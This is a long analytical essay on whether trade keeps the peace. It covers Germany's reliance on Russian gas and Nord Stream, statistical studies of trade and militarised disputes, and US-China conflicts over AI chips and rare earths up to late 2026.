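| Year | Share of German gas imports |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 5% |
| 1980 | 34% |
| 1990 | 49% |
| 2000 | 46% |
| 2014 | 39% |
| 2016 | 35% |
| 2020 | 55% |

The shares up to 2014 are calculated from official import figures collected by OSW, a state-funded research institute in Warsaw. The 2016 share comes from Bros and colleagues, and the 2020 share comes from OSW's *A dangerous dependence on Russia* (2022). Differences in how the sources count gas may explain part of the jump after 2016. The shares would be lower if measured against all German gas supplies, including gas from Germany's own fields.

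In 2005 President Vladimir Putin and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder attended the signing of an agreement for Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea that opened in 2011 and carried gas directly from Russia to Germany. In 2015, the year after Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, and several European firms agreed to double its capacity by building Nord Stream 2. German politicians described the project as purely commercial. Germany halted the approval process for the finished pipeline on 22 February 2022, after Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent and two days before Russia invaded.

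### Who could pressure whom

Before either of these deals existed, the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how Nazi Germany had gained influence over south-eastern Europe by trading with it. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, but Bulgaria accounted for only a little over 1 per cent of Germany's. Either government could stop the trade, but only Bulgaria would suffer badly. Hirschman argued that the ability to stop trade is a source of power, and that this power is greater when the other country gains a lot from the trade and would struggle to replace it. It also increases if influential people there earn their living from the trade.

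Germany's overall trade did not depend much on Russia, which was only its 16th-largest export market in 2016. But Russia supplied 35 per cent of Germany's gas imports that year, and Germany bought 22 per cent of Russia's gas exports. These shares don't look very unequal, but they don't measure how quickly each side could find a substitute.

About half of German homes used gas for heating. Germany had no terminal for liquefied natural gas, which ships can bring from many countries. In February 2022, OSW expected the first one to open in 2025 at the earliest. The Russian government could give up some of its export income for a winter more easily than German households could go without heat.

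Over several years the advantage shifted to Germany. Russia could not redirect a pipeline from western Siberia to another customer, but Germany could hire floating terminals to import liquefied gas. S&P Global (2022) reported in July that the German government wanted four of them running by the end of 2023, with enough capacity to replace almost half the gas Germany had imported from Russia in 2021. Russia stopped deliveries through Nord Stream at the start of September 2022. By early 2024 other suppliers had replaced the Russian share, according to Table.Media's *Climate in Numbers* (2024), although some Russian gas still arrived by indirect routes.

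Each country could therefore hurt the other, but Russia could do it sooner. The initial Russian drive on Kyiv suggests that Putin expected a short war, and a leader who expected one had little reason to worry about losing customers by 2024. OSW thought dependence on gas was already limiting Germany's freedom of action before the invasion, but Russia's leverage did not keep Germany neutral afterwards.

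Hirschman's point about influential people also applies to the gas trade. OSW lists the chemical company BASF and the energy companies E.ON and RWE among the strongest advocates of closer gas ties with Russia. Schröder took a senior post at the Nord Stream company weeks after leaving office. Polls cited by OSW showed that around three fifths of Germans also supported Nord Stream 2 before the invasion.

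As a remedy, Hirschman wanted to take away individual nations' power to control and interrupt trade. The coal and steel treaty came close to doing this for two products. The nearest equivalent for gas was the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which set common rules for energy trade and investment. Russia signed it but never ratified it.

### What Germany learned about Russian intentions

German companies learned a great deal about the Russian gas industry through the gas trade. Some owned shares in Siberian gas fields, and a business association counted 6,200 German-owned companies in Russia. Gazprom also learned about the German market when it and Wintershall, a subsidiary of BASF, built their own pipeline network in Germany in the 1990s. Bros and colleagues note that Gazprom found out what it cost to distribute gas there, so German buyers lost an advantage in price negotiations.

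A German minister could not have learned from any of this whether Putin would invade Ukraine because, as in July 1914, very few people would make the decision. Germans also tended to interpret what they did see as ordinary business. Gazprom and Wintershall once cut supplies to VNG, a gas company in eastern Germany, to make it accept higher prices. Germans saw this as a commercial dispute, so it did not harm Russia's reputation as a reliable supplier.

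According to OSW, German leaders thought Russia would never use gas for political pressure because it needed the income. They also considered Russia a reliable supplier because deliveries had continued throughout the Cold War.

A much stronger warning came in 2021. Six years earlier, BASF had given Gazprom control of Germany's largest gas storage site, at Rehden, in exchange for a stake in a Siberian field. At the start of the winter of 2021–22, German storage sites were 68 per cent full on average, but Rehden was 8 per cent full. Gazprom was fulfilling its long-term contracts but had largely stopped selling extra gas, and the Russian side hinted that more would come once Nord Stream 2 opened. German officials took this as an attempt to speed up the pipeline's approval. In hindsight, a government that planned a war and wanted Germany to be vulnerable would also have left the storage nearly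 empty.

The British had made the opposite mistake in the naval scare of 1909, when they read too much into early work at German shipyards. In both cases, commercial contact showed that something had really changed, but not why.

American and British intelligence agencies warned for weeks of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, using sources unrelated to the gas trade. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave overland. Even OSW, a sharp critic of German policy, wrote the day before the invasion that Nord Stream 2 would most likely open sooner or later.

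Trade arguably kept the peace between the trading partners themselves, since Germany and Russia did not go to war with each other. Gartzke and Lupu make a similar point about 1914. But Russia and Ukraine went to war despite dense ties of their own, including a widely shared language, millions of family connections and decades of joint industry. Much of Russia's gas also reached Europe through Ukraine, which gave Moscow a reason to avoid a war there.

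Nord Stream weakened Russia's reason to avoid war with Ukraine. OSW believes Russia's main aim for the second pipeline was always to bypass Ukraine. If so, Germany's deal made Russia and Ukraine less dependent on each other before they fought. The effect may have been small, though. Russian gas kept flowing through Ukraine until the end of 2024, nearly three years into the war, so the transit route was evidently a weak restraint.

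### Did the policy work before it failed?

Defenders of the gas trade can cite its first twenty years. Bösch argues that the 1970 contract helped prepare the way for Brandt's treaties with the east, and that energy kept the two sides cooperating through the crises of 1980 and 1981. He also finds that Moscow hardly ever used gas to pressure Western countries, because it did not want to endanger its most important export market. DW's *Russian gas in Germany* reports that several academics and business leaders see the deal as a turning point in the Cold War. When Moscow accepted German reunification in 1990, many Germans concluded that decades of patient engagement had worked.

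The timing supports the claim about détente, since the gas contract came six months before West Germany's treaty with the Soviet Union. But in that treaty West Germany accepted Europe's post-war borders, which Moscow had wanted for years. The gas trade did not slow the arms race. In the late 1970s, while gas deliveries were growing rapidly, the Soviet Union was deploying new nuclear missiles that could reach Western Europe.

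Some of Bösch's evidence suggests that energy trade may have helped German reunification by weakening East Germany, whether or not it made Moscow trust the West Germans. After 1979 the Soviet Union sold more energy to the West to earn hard currency, which left less for its allies. In 1982 it cut their contracted supplies by 10 per cent, with exceptions for Poland and Cuba. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, reportedly asked the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev why he would risk East Germany's existence over two million tons of oil. East Germany came to rely on West German loans worth billions of marks. The Soviet government was also desperate for money in 1990, and West Germany offered it large credits.

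The view that Germany's gas policy failed only after the Cold War is partly right. Dependence alone can't explain the change, because Germany bought a larger share of its imported gas from Moscow in 1990 than in 2014. But during the Cold War, the United States had troops in West Germany, and Moscow already ruled Ukraine. The Soviet Union had no plan in Europe that cutting off German gas would have helped, so its reliable deliveries were weak evidence of what Russia would do once it had such a plan.

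Germany's decision to go ahead with Nord Stream 2 after Russia seized Crimea is much harder to defend than the 1970 gas deal, because better evidence was available. Gas disputes between Russia and Ukraine had alarmed Europe in 2006 and 2009, and Russia had fought a war with Georgia in 2008. By 2017 even Bros and colleagues, whose study the German Foreign Office had funded, advised Germany not to expect the gas trade to improve security much. Germany had also let its armed forces run down while Russia modernised its own. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion to rebuild Germany's forces.

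Under Copeland's theory, the effect of the gas trade depends on what Moscow expected from it. Gazprom had invested in new fields because it expected European demand to grow, but demand levelled off after 2009, and forecasts showed German consumption falling from about 2030, which would leave Russia with less to lose if the trade ended. But in early 2022 Russia had a finished pipeline and could expect good sales for several more years, so pessimism about trade is unlikely to be the main explanation for the war.

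### Differences between the two relationships

| | France and West Germany from the 1950s | Germany and Russia, 1970–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Common institutions | An independent authority and a court with binding powers | Company contracts and forums for discussion |
| Duty to disclose | Prices, and other data and investment plans on request | No comparable duty to a joint authority |
| Symmetry | The same rules for both countries' industries | Gas flowed one way, and Russia could do harm sooner |
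| Regime type | Two democracies | A democracy and, for most of the period, an authoritarian state |
| Outside guarantees | American protection for both | American protection for Germany but not for Ukraine |

Two cases can't show which of these five differences mattered most, and some probably depended on others. The United States protected both France and West Germany, so sharing information about heavy industry was less risky for them and the transparency-security trade-off was mild. Democracies also have more trouble hiding a new steelworks from journalists and opposition politicians, so they give up less by agreeing to declare it.

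Russia's government depended on income from oil and gas and regarded control over them as a matter of national sovereignty. Bros and colleagues describe how the government increasingly resisted the German idea of interdependence under common rules. It would probably have refused an authority like the one for coal and steel, but Germany might have learned something from a refusal in the 1990s or 2000s.

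Disclosure duties and common rules also make other information easier to interpret. Gazprom broke no rule by leaving Rehden almost empty, because German law let storage companies decide how much gas to keep. Officials could therefore treat the empty storage as a commercial decision. If the law had set a minimum level, they would have seen a violation months before the invasion and would have had to ask why Gazprom was willing to break the law. Germany introduced compulsory minimum levels in the spring of 2022, after the war had begun.

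## What statistical studies of trade and conflict find

The cases so far involve only a few countries, and there are several possible explanations in each case for why they armed or fought. Statistical studies instead look for an average effect across thousands of pairs of states. They are most useful for judging whether trade makes fighting less likely, and much less useful for studying arms races or what rivals learn about each other.

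### Pairs, years and disputes

In most of these studies, each observation is a pair of states, called a dyad, in one year, such as Britain and Germany in 1905. Researchers record how much the two traded and whether they had a militarised dispute, in which one threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They then estimate how the risk of a dispute changes with trade, holding constant other factors such as distance, alliances, forms of government and relative power.

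*Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) covers nearly 10,000 pairs of states from 1885 to 1992. Britain and Germany can supply at most thirty observations up to 1914, and they went to war in only one of those years. Because the study also includes years without war, it partly answers Gartzke and Lupu's objection to judging trade by 1914 alone.

Disputes are rare. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) uses data for 1950 to 2000 in which about one observation in 220 involved at least a display of force. Fewer than a fifth of those were wars with 1,000 or more military deaths.

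Some disputes are also trivial. When Peru's navy seized American fishing boats in waters that Peru claimed, the standard dataset recorded the seizure as a use of force, which ranks four on a five-point scale. News coverage also affects the count, because shots fired across a border would be reported in Western Europe but often go unnoticed in Africa. Oneal and Russett therefore ran a separate analysis of the disputes in which at least one member of the armed forces died.

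### How much difference trade makes

In earlier work, Oneal and Russett estimated that a dispute was 43 per cent less likely between two states that both depended on their trade with each other than between a typical pair. *Causes of Peace* uses a harder test, which is whether trade over the previous seven years helps to predict a fatal dispute after allowing for any fatal disputes the pair had in those years.

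In the model, two neighbouring minor powers with little trade, no alliance and no recent fatal dispute have a 0.86 per cent chance of starting one in any year. Raising their trade to the 90th percentile for neighbouring pairs lowers the chance to 0.58 per cent, a fall of about a third. If those risks stayed constant for fifty years, the chance of at least one fatal dispute would fall from about 35 to 25 per cent.

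Other factors made more difference in the same model. Going from a low to a high level of democracy cut the risk by 86 per cent, and a similar rise in shared membership of international organisations cut it by 43 per cent. Alliances had almost no effect. When trade, democracy and shared memberships all rose together, the risk fell by 95 per cent. France and West Germany had all three, so their peace is weak evidence of what trade alone can do.

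The result for trade is also less stable than the one for democracy. Beck, Katz and Tucker found in 1998 that trade no longer had a significant effect once they accounted for how long each pair of states had been at peace. Oneal and Russett object that a long peace may be partly a result of trade, so this method can hide some of trade's effect. In an independent check in 2000, Bennett and Stam found that trade was associated with peace in nine of twelve tests, and democracy in all twelve.

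The results also depend on which pairs of states are studied. Most pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have little to fight about whether or not they trade. Oneal and Russett's *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999) repeated their critics' analysis for 1950 to 1992 and found no relationship between trade and peace across all pairs. It did find one among neighbours and pairs that included a major power, where most of the disputes occurred.

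### Two ways to measure dependence

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found that extensive interdependence made disputes more likely but had little influence on wars. Her data covered 1870 to 1938 and contained 14,341 observations, 270 disputes and 14 wars.

Part of the disagreement concerns what counts as interdependence. Oneal and Russett divide a pair's trade with each other by each state's gross domestic product (GDP) and take the lower result, because they expect the less dependent state to be freer to use force. Barbieri starts with each state's share of its total trade that goes to or comes from the other. She calculates three things from those shares:

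- Salience is the square root of the two shares multiplied together, so it is high when both states do much of their trade with each other.
- Symmetry is one minus the difference between the shares.
- Interdependence is salience multiplied by symmetry.

The following example applies both methods to two imaginary pairs of states.

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with each other | 50 | 50 |
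| GDP | 1,000 and 200 | 2,000 and 2,000 |
| Total trade | 400 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Trade with each other, as a share of GDP | 5% and 25% | 2.5% and 2.5% |
| Oneal and Russett's measure | 5% | 2.5% |
| Trade with each other, as a share of total trade | 12.5% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Salience | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Symmetry | 0.625 | 1 |
| Barbieri's interdependence | 0.156 | 0.5 |

A and B are twice as interdependent as C and D on Oneal and Russett's measure, but less than a third as interdependent on Barbieri's. C and D score high on Barbieri's measure because they trade so little overall that one partner can easily account for half of their trade. If closed economies also tend to have more disputes, Barbieri's measure will associate interdependence with conflict.

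Gartzke and Li argued that this difference could explain the conflicting results. Oneal (2003), in *Measuring Interdependence and Its Pacific Benefits*, agreed and said trade share was not a good measure of interdependence. Barbieri and Peters (2003), in *Measure for Mis-measure*, rejected the explanation. They objected that Gartzke and Li had used measures incompatible with Barbieri's, and ran new tests that controlled for openness to trade.

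The choice of control variables may matter as much as the measure of trade. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not control for distance, so she may have attributed conflicts to trade that arose because the states were neighbours. In 2007 Xiang, Xu and Keteku traced her result to her failure to control for the two states' power. Both criticisms make her finding weak evidence that trade causes disputes.

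Oneal and Russett's measure fits the claim about cost more closely, because a government deciding whether to fight would care how much its economy might lose. But the measure doesn't show how easily a country could replace the lost trade. Germany's total trade with Russia, for example, would not have shown how much German homes relied on Russian gas.

Neither measure is a good test of the claim that trade gives states information about each other. Oil worth 50 that arrives through a pipeline may involve a few dozen people, while machinery of the same value may require engineers to spend months in the other country. Dividing by GDP makes the problem worse. State A's GDP is five times B's, but A doesn't necessarily learn only a fifth as much from the same trade.

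### Finance

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer tested their theory of costly signals in *Investing in the Peace* and found that financial ties were associated with peace independently of trade. Investors can leave a country faster than a manufacturer can find new customers, so a government that threatens war may drive out capital within days. French lenders, for example, withdrew money from Berlin during the Agadir crisis.

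In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), which covers 1950 to 1992, Gartzke measured how open each country was to foreign capital by counting its government's restrictions on moving money across the border. Openness was associated with fewer disputes between pairs of countries, and trade between the two no longer had a clear effect once he accounted for openness.

This is an important challenge to the focus on trade, but it doesn't show that financial ties between rivals restrain them. The measure records a country's rules on capital from anywhere, so two countries could both be very open and have almost no money invested in each other. Governments that expect peace may also be more willing to lift restrictions.

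### Peace also causes trade

Countries at peace would trade more even if trade did nothing to keep the peace, because merchants who expect a war look for customers elsewhere, and governments restrict trade with enemies and encourage it with friends. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* adds that political alignment and geography influence both trade and war, which makes it even harder to separate cause from effect.

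Disputes seem to reduce trade, though estimates of the loss vary. Oneal and Russett put it at 8 per cent. Martin and colleagues later found that trade in the year of a dispute was about 20 per cent below the level expected without one by one method, and 38 per cent below by another. In their preferred estimate, trade took about 17 years to recover.

One way to separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade is to use trade from several years earlier, since a dispute in 1980 can't have reduced trade in 1976. But an older quarrel may have both reduced trade in 1976 and caused the dispute in 1980. Another way is to estimate the two effects together, with an equation for each.

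Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny took the second approach in 2004. They found that conflict reduced trade but that trade did not significantly reduce conflict. The next year, Kim and Rousseau found that trade increased conflict. However, Goenner (2011), in *Simultaneity between Trade and Conflict*, found errors in their data. For example, the data recorded no previous years of peace between Canada and the United States at any time from 1920 to 1992. When Goenner corrected the errors, their result was no longer significant.

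Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, re-analysed the data from both studies. They argued that Keshk and colleagues had left distance out of the conflict equation, and that Kim and Rousseau had not properly accounted for the size or power of the two states. When they included distance, they found that trade reduced conflict in Keshk and colleagues' data. They also thought the original results made little sense, because if violence damages trade, leaders who ignored the loss would be acting irrationally. This argument is less secure than their statistics because, as Morrow pointed out, a rival can exploit a state's fear of losing trade.

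Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins (2010), in *Trade and Conflict*, answered that distance is hard to define for this purpose. Researchers usually measure it between capitals, but wars tend to start near borders, and moving a capital does not change the danger of war with a neighbour. They tried many combinations of data and definitions, running 36 versions by Goenner's count. Trade significantly increased conflict in eight versions, significantly reduced it in eight others, and had no significant effect in most of the rest. The finding that conflict reduces trade was much more consistent.

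Goenner tried to settle the matter with better instruments. An instrument is something that affects trade but influences conflict only through trade, so any conflict it helps to predict must be due to trade. The instruments used by Keshk and colleagues and by Kim and Rousseau failed a statistical test of this requirement. One of Goenner's instruments was the two countries' past trade. The other was the difference in their land per person, on the theory that a country with plenty of land and a crowded one have more to sell each other. Using these, he found that trade and conflict each reduced the other.

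Past trade is a questionable instrument, because the same political reasons that kept two countries at peace may also have led them to trade heavily for years. The test Goenner used compares instruments with one another, so it can't prove that any of them is sound. His result also depended on including distance in the conflict equation. When he dropped it, the effect of trade was no longer significant and the instruments failed the test.

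There are good reasons to include distance, so on balance this exchange supports a modest peaceful effect of trade. But the effect is too fragile to count for much in predicting how two particular rivals will behave. There is stronger evidence that conflict damages trade.

### Trade with third countries

A country that trades with many others has less to lose from a quarrel with any one of them. Martin and colleagues built a bargaining model like Fearon's around this point. In the model, two states lose more by fighting when they trade more with each other, but less when they trade more with third countries, because each can get similar goods elsewhere.

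They tested the model by estimating the risk of military conflict in 2000, then estimating what that risk would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. The table gives the average risk for a pair of countries in one year.

| Distance between the two countries | Actual trade in 2000 | Trade with each other at 1970 level | Trade with third countries at 1970 level | Both at 1970 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
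| Under 1,000 km | 3.31% | 4.63% | 1.93% | 2.74% |
| 1,000–2,000 km | 1.32% | 1.71% | 1.01% | 1.21% |
| 2,000–5,000 km | 0.24% | 0.36% | 0.13% | 0.16% |
| Over 5,000 km | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

For close neighbours, growth in trade with each other lowered the risk of conflict, but growth in trade with everyone else raised it by slightly more. Overall, the risk rose by about a fifth, from 2.74 to 3.31 per cent, roughly as much as it would with ten fewer years of peace between the two countries.

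To check that trade was the cause, Martin and colleagues used the lower tariffs that the European Community began offering poorer countries in 1971, which helped a country sell to Europe but had no obvious connection with its quarrels with its neighbours. They report that their findings held. When they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the finding on trade with third countries still held, but they no longer found that trade between the two countries reduced conflict. They attribute the second result to poor trade data for countries in conflict. Another possible explanation is that countries with good relations trade more and fight less for reasons that have little to do with trade.

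The model depends on war leaving a country's trade with third countries mostly intact. In the data from 1950 to 2000, a dispute had little effect on that trade. But in 1914 the Royal Navy could also block Germany's overseas trade with third countries, so having many trading partners protected Germany less than the model implies.

Distance also limits what these estimates can show about great powers. Washington and Moscow are nearly 8,000 kilometres apart, which puts them in the group where the average risk of conflict was 0.03 per cent in 2000 and trade hardly changed it. Most pairs in that group are not nuclear rivals, so the group's average gives little idea of how more trade would have affected the risk between the superpowers.

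Other work suggests that the average effect of trade hides differences between pairs of countries. *The complex structure of commercial peace contrasting trade interdependence, asymmetry, and multipolarity* (Gartzke 2016) argues that economic ties can help or hinder cooperation, depending partly on how one-sided they are. According to *Microchips and sneakers*, the effect also depends on what the two countries trade. Trade can promote peace when neither side gains much power from it, but this effect can fade as the weaker state becomes better at exploiting what it gains.

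### Arms spending

The studies above explain disputes and wars, not arms races. They count a year in which two countries arm against each other without threatening force as a year of peace, so their results leave out most of the Cold War build-up. Martin and colleagues included military spending, but only to check that it did not explain their findings about trade.

Arming is harder to study between pairs of states because each government has one military budget for all its rivals. Germany's total military spending in 1912 and 1913, for example, would not show that the naval race was slowing, because the army was growing at the same time.

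*Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) reviews research on how openness to trade affects a state's incentive to arm. *Arming in the Global Economy* (2020), which they wrote with Yoto Yotov, models two adversaries that arm to win control of a disputed resource, such as an oilfield. If the adversaries trade with each other, a state that wins more of the resource will have more to export to its rival, which lowers the price. Winning is then worth less, so there is less reason to arm. But if they sell to a friendly third country instead, trade can make the resource more valuable and give both a reason to arm more.

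As in Martin and colleagues' finding about disputes, the prediction is that trade between rivals and trade with others have opposite effects. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov tested it on the years around the end of the Cold War and described the supporting evidence as only suggestive. Military spending changed in those years for many other reasons, including the disappearance of the Soviet Union. The model also leaves out what the two sides learn about each other, so if its predictions held, they would support the claim that trade reduces arming but not the idea of organic transparency.

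### Students, migrants and information

In *Trade and War*, Martin, Gartzke and Zhang (2015) sort the possible effects of trade into those that constrain states, inform them and transform them, which correspond closely to the claims about cost, information and regard. They consider the evidence inconclusive. A link between trade and peace can't show which claim is right, because the trade figures would be the same under all three.

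Oneal and Russett offer indirect evidence about how trade might keep the peace. If trade works by letting states signal their resolve, interdependent states might still threaten each other but stop before anyone is killed. However, interdependence was associated with fewer disputes both with and without deaths. Oneal and Russett conclude that any signalling must take place mostly through politics and diplomacy, without threats of force. Such signals are deliberate, so they are not organic transparency.

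Spilimbergo found in *Democracy and Foreign Education* (2009) that students who had trained in democratic countries seemed to promote democracy at home. This gives some support to Richmond's view that exchanges helped to change the Soviet Union, but Spilimbergo did not study whether the students' home countries became less likely to fight. Barceló examined conflict directly in *Are Western-Educated Leaders Less Prone to Initiate Militarized Disputes?* (2020). Among more than 900 leaders of non-Western countries, he found that those who had studied in the West started fewer disputes. They may have learned something useful about Western countries or come to like them, but their family backgrounds may also explain the result, since families that can send a child abroad differ from others in many ways.

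Migration can have the opposite effect. Salehyan found in 2008 that refugee flows between two countries made military disputes between them more likely. Refugees may know a great deal about the government they fled, but their arrival can create a new dispute between the two governments.

Cultural tours and scientific papers with authors in both countries are easy to count, but reverse causation is an especially serious problem with them because governments can approve or block such contact directly. When contact follows politics, as it did in the Soviet-American exchanges, a simple comparison of countries would show more joint research between friendly states even if the research had no effect on their friendship.

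Two studies come closer to measuring information. Bearce and Omori, in *How Do Commercial Institutions Promote Peace?* (2005), compared regional trade organisations to test whether they prevented conflict by increasing trade, sharing military information or bringing leaders together regularly. They found the most support for the meetings. Early and Gartzke, in *Spying from Space* (2021), found that reconnaissance satellites were associated with fewer serious disputes, which suggests that being able to see a rival's forces can help keep the peace. But neither satellites nor formal meetings between leaders involve the ordinary contact of merchants and scientists.

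In one version of Martin and colleagues' analysis, trade between two countries began to fall about three years before a military dispute. Businesses may have sensed trouble coming, or the same political quarrel may have reduced trade first and led to force later. The early fall is uncertain, because it was no longer significant when the researchers used Switzerland instead of the United States as the point of comparison. Even if businesses did foresee the dispute, the trade figures can't show whether they told their governments.

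## Trade and chips between the United States and China

Martin and colleagues found signs that trade starts to fall a few years before a military dispute. Trade between the United States and China has been falling too, but mostly because the two governments have taxed and restricted it, not because merchants foresaw a conflict. The two economies still depend on each other, and since 2022 each government has tried to use that dependence against the other. Much of the fight has been over chips used to train AI.

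### How much each depends on the other

According to official US figures, US goods imports from China fell from about $439 billion in 2024 to about $308 billion in 2025, when the United States raised tariffs sharply. US exports to China fell from about $143 billion to $106 billion over the same period. China supplied more than a fifth of US goods imports in 2017. Its share fell by eight percentage points by 2024, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), and was about 9 per cent in 2025.

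Decoupling, the deliberate cutting of ties between two countries, has gone less far than it appears from these figures. Total US imports kept rising up to 2024 as companies bought more from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan, and many factories in those countries use Chinese parts. China Focus also cites a study of Japanese multinationals in China between 2012 and 2022, in which 81 per cent took at least one step to reduce their risk but no more than a fifth decoupled.

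Rerouting trade through other countries reduces organic transparency more than it reduces interdependence. An American company that buys from an assembler in Vietnam may still rely on components from Guangdong, but its purchasing staff no longer visit the factory that makes them.

The most important dependence involves a few products. China produces roughly 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and refines an even larger share. These metals are used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and disk drives. The United States and its allies dominate the design of advanced chips and the machines and software needed to make them. American sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

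As with German gas, the value of trade is a poor measure of this kind of dependence. The US Geological Survey valued American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals from all countries in 2024 at only about $170 million, but a car factory can't finish cars without rare-earth magnets.

### Seeing into a network and cutting others off

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how governments exploit such bottlenecks. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can make the company that runs it reveal what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which guards could watch every cell. The government can also shut a rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

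One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

The panopticon effect resembles organic transparency, but it is coercive. In both cases a government learns about a rival from ordinary commerce. In the panopticon effect, the government forces the network's hub to hand over the information, and the rival may get nothing in return. As in the trust model, one-sided surveillance does less than mutual visibility to stop a race, and it gives the rival a reason to leave the network.

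The two effects also conflict, because a government that cuts a rival off from a network can no longer watch what the rival does there.

### Chip controls and rare-earth controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The bureau tightened the rules a year later, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the aim was to keep China from obtaining technology to modernise its military.

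US export controls can apply to chips made in other countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence if the manufacturer used American tools or software. The United States also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, to adopt similar restrictions.

Companies kept finding ways around the rules. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, redesigned two chips for China so that they fell just below the limits. It cut the speed at which they exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its AI models. The US government banned exports of the modified chips to China in 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20.

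China also controlled supplies that foreign manufacturers depended on. In April 2025, after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Some Western carmakers soon had to halt production. Foreign companies complained that they had to give details of their products and customers when applying for licences, so the controls gave Beijing some power to gather information about supply networks as well as to disrupt them.

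The main moves that followed were:

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| May | Requires licences for sales of chip-design software to China | Continues to restrict magnets |
| July | Drops the software requirement | Agrees to resume licensing magnets for US firms |
| August | Approves sales of the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds | Urges companies to avoid the H20, citing security concerns |
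| September | Extends its controls to companies at least half owned by listed firms | Accuses Nvidia of breaking an antitrust agreement |
| October | Threatens an extra 100 per cent tariff | Announces much wider rare-earth controls, covering some goods made abroad |
| November | Suspends the September rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year |

The July exchange was unusual because American officials had previously refused to bargain over security controls. Some former officials told the Congressional Research Service's sources that such bargaining contradicted past practice. Each side still had its advantage and had learned how quickly the other could do damage.

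### The truce and its extension

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to the November suspensions when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The truce also lowered some tariffs and committed China to buying American soybeans. As part of the truce, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries until 9 November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

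On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce, to 10 January 2027. He said the governments were exploring a bigger deal but did not promise one by then, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. China was meeting its commitment on soybeans but buying too little of other farm products. US officials also said rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

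China matched this on 9 November, a day before the original deadline, by continuing to suspend some of its trade measures (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026). Four days later, officials held the first meeting of a Board of Trade that Trump and Xi had set up in May. They were also discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites a consultant who said both sides might start with farm trade because it was relatively easy and could build trust. Chips were much harder to negotiate than farm trade.

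Three days before that meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, which rules on physical exports did not clearly cover. Under the new rule, data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify the people using their chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sellers also need licences to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted.

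### What the smuggling cases show about commercial knowledge

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, added to the pressure for the new rule. American authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him on 23 November.

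At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators from both parties were hostile. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

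The US government had to investigate Megaspeed deliberately, despite the organic transparency that might be expected from Nvidia's billions of dollars in sales to the company. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, its agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Sellers have little commercial reason to question large orders, and smugglers have a strong incentive to make theirs look normal.

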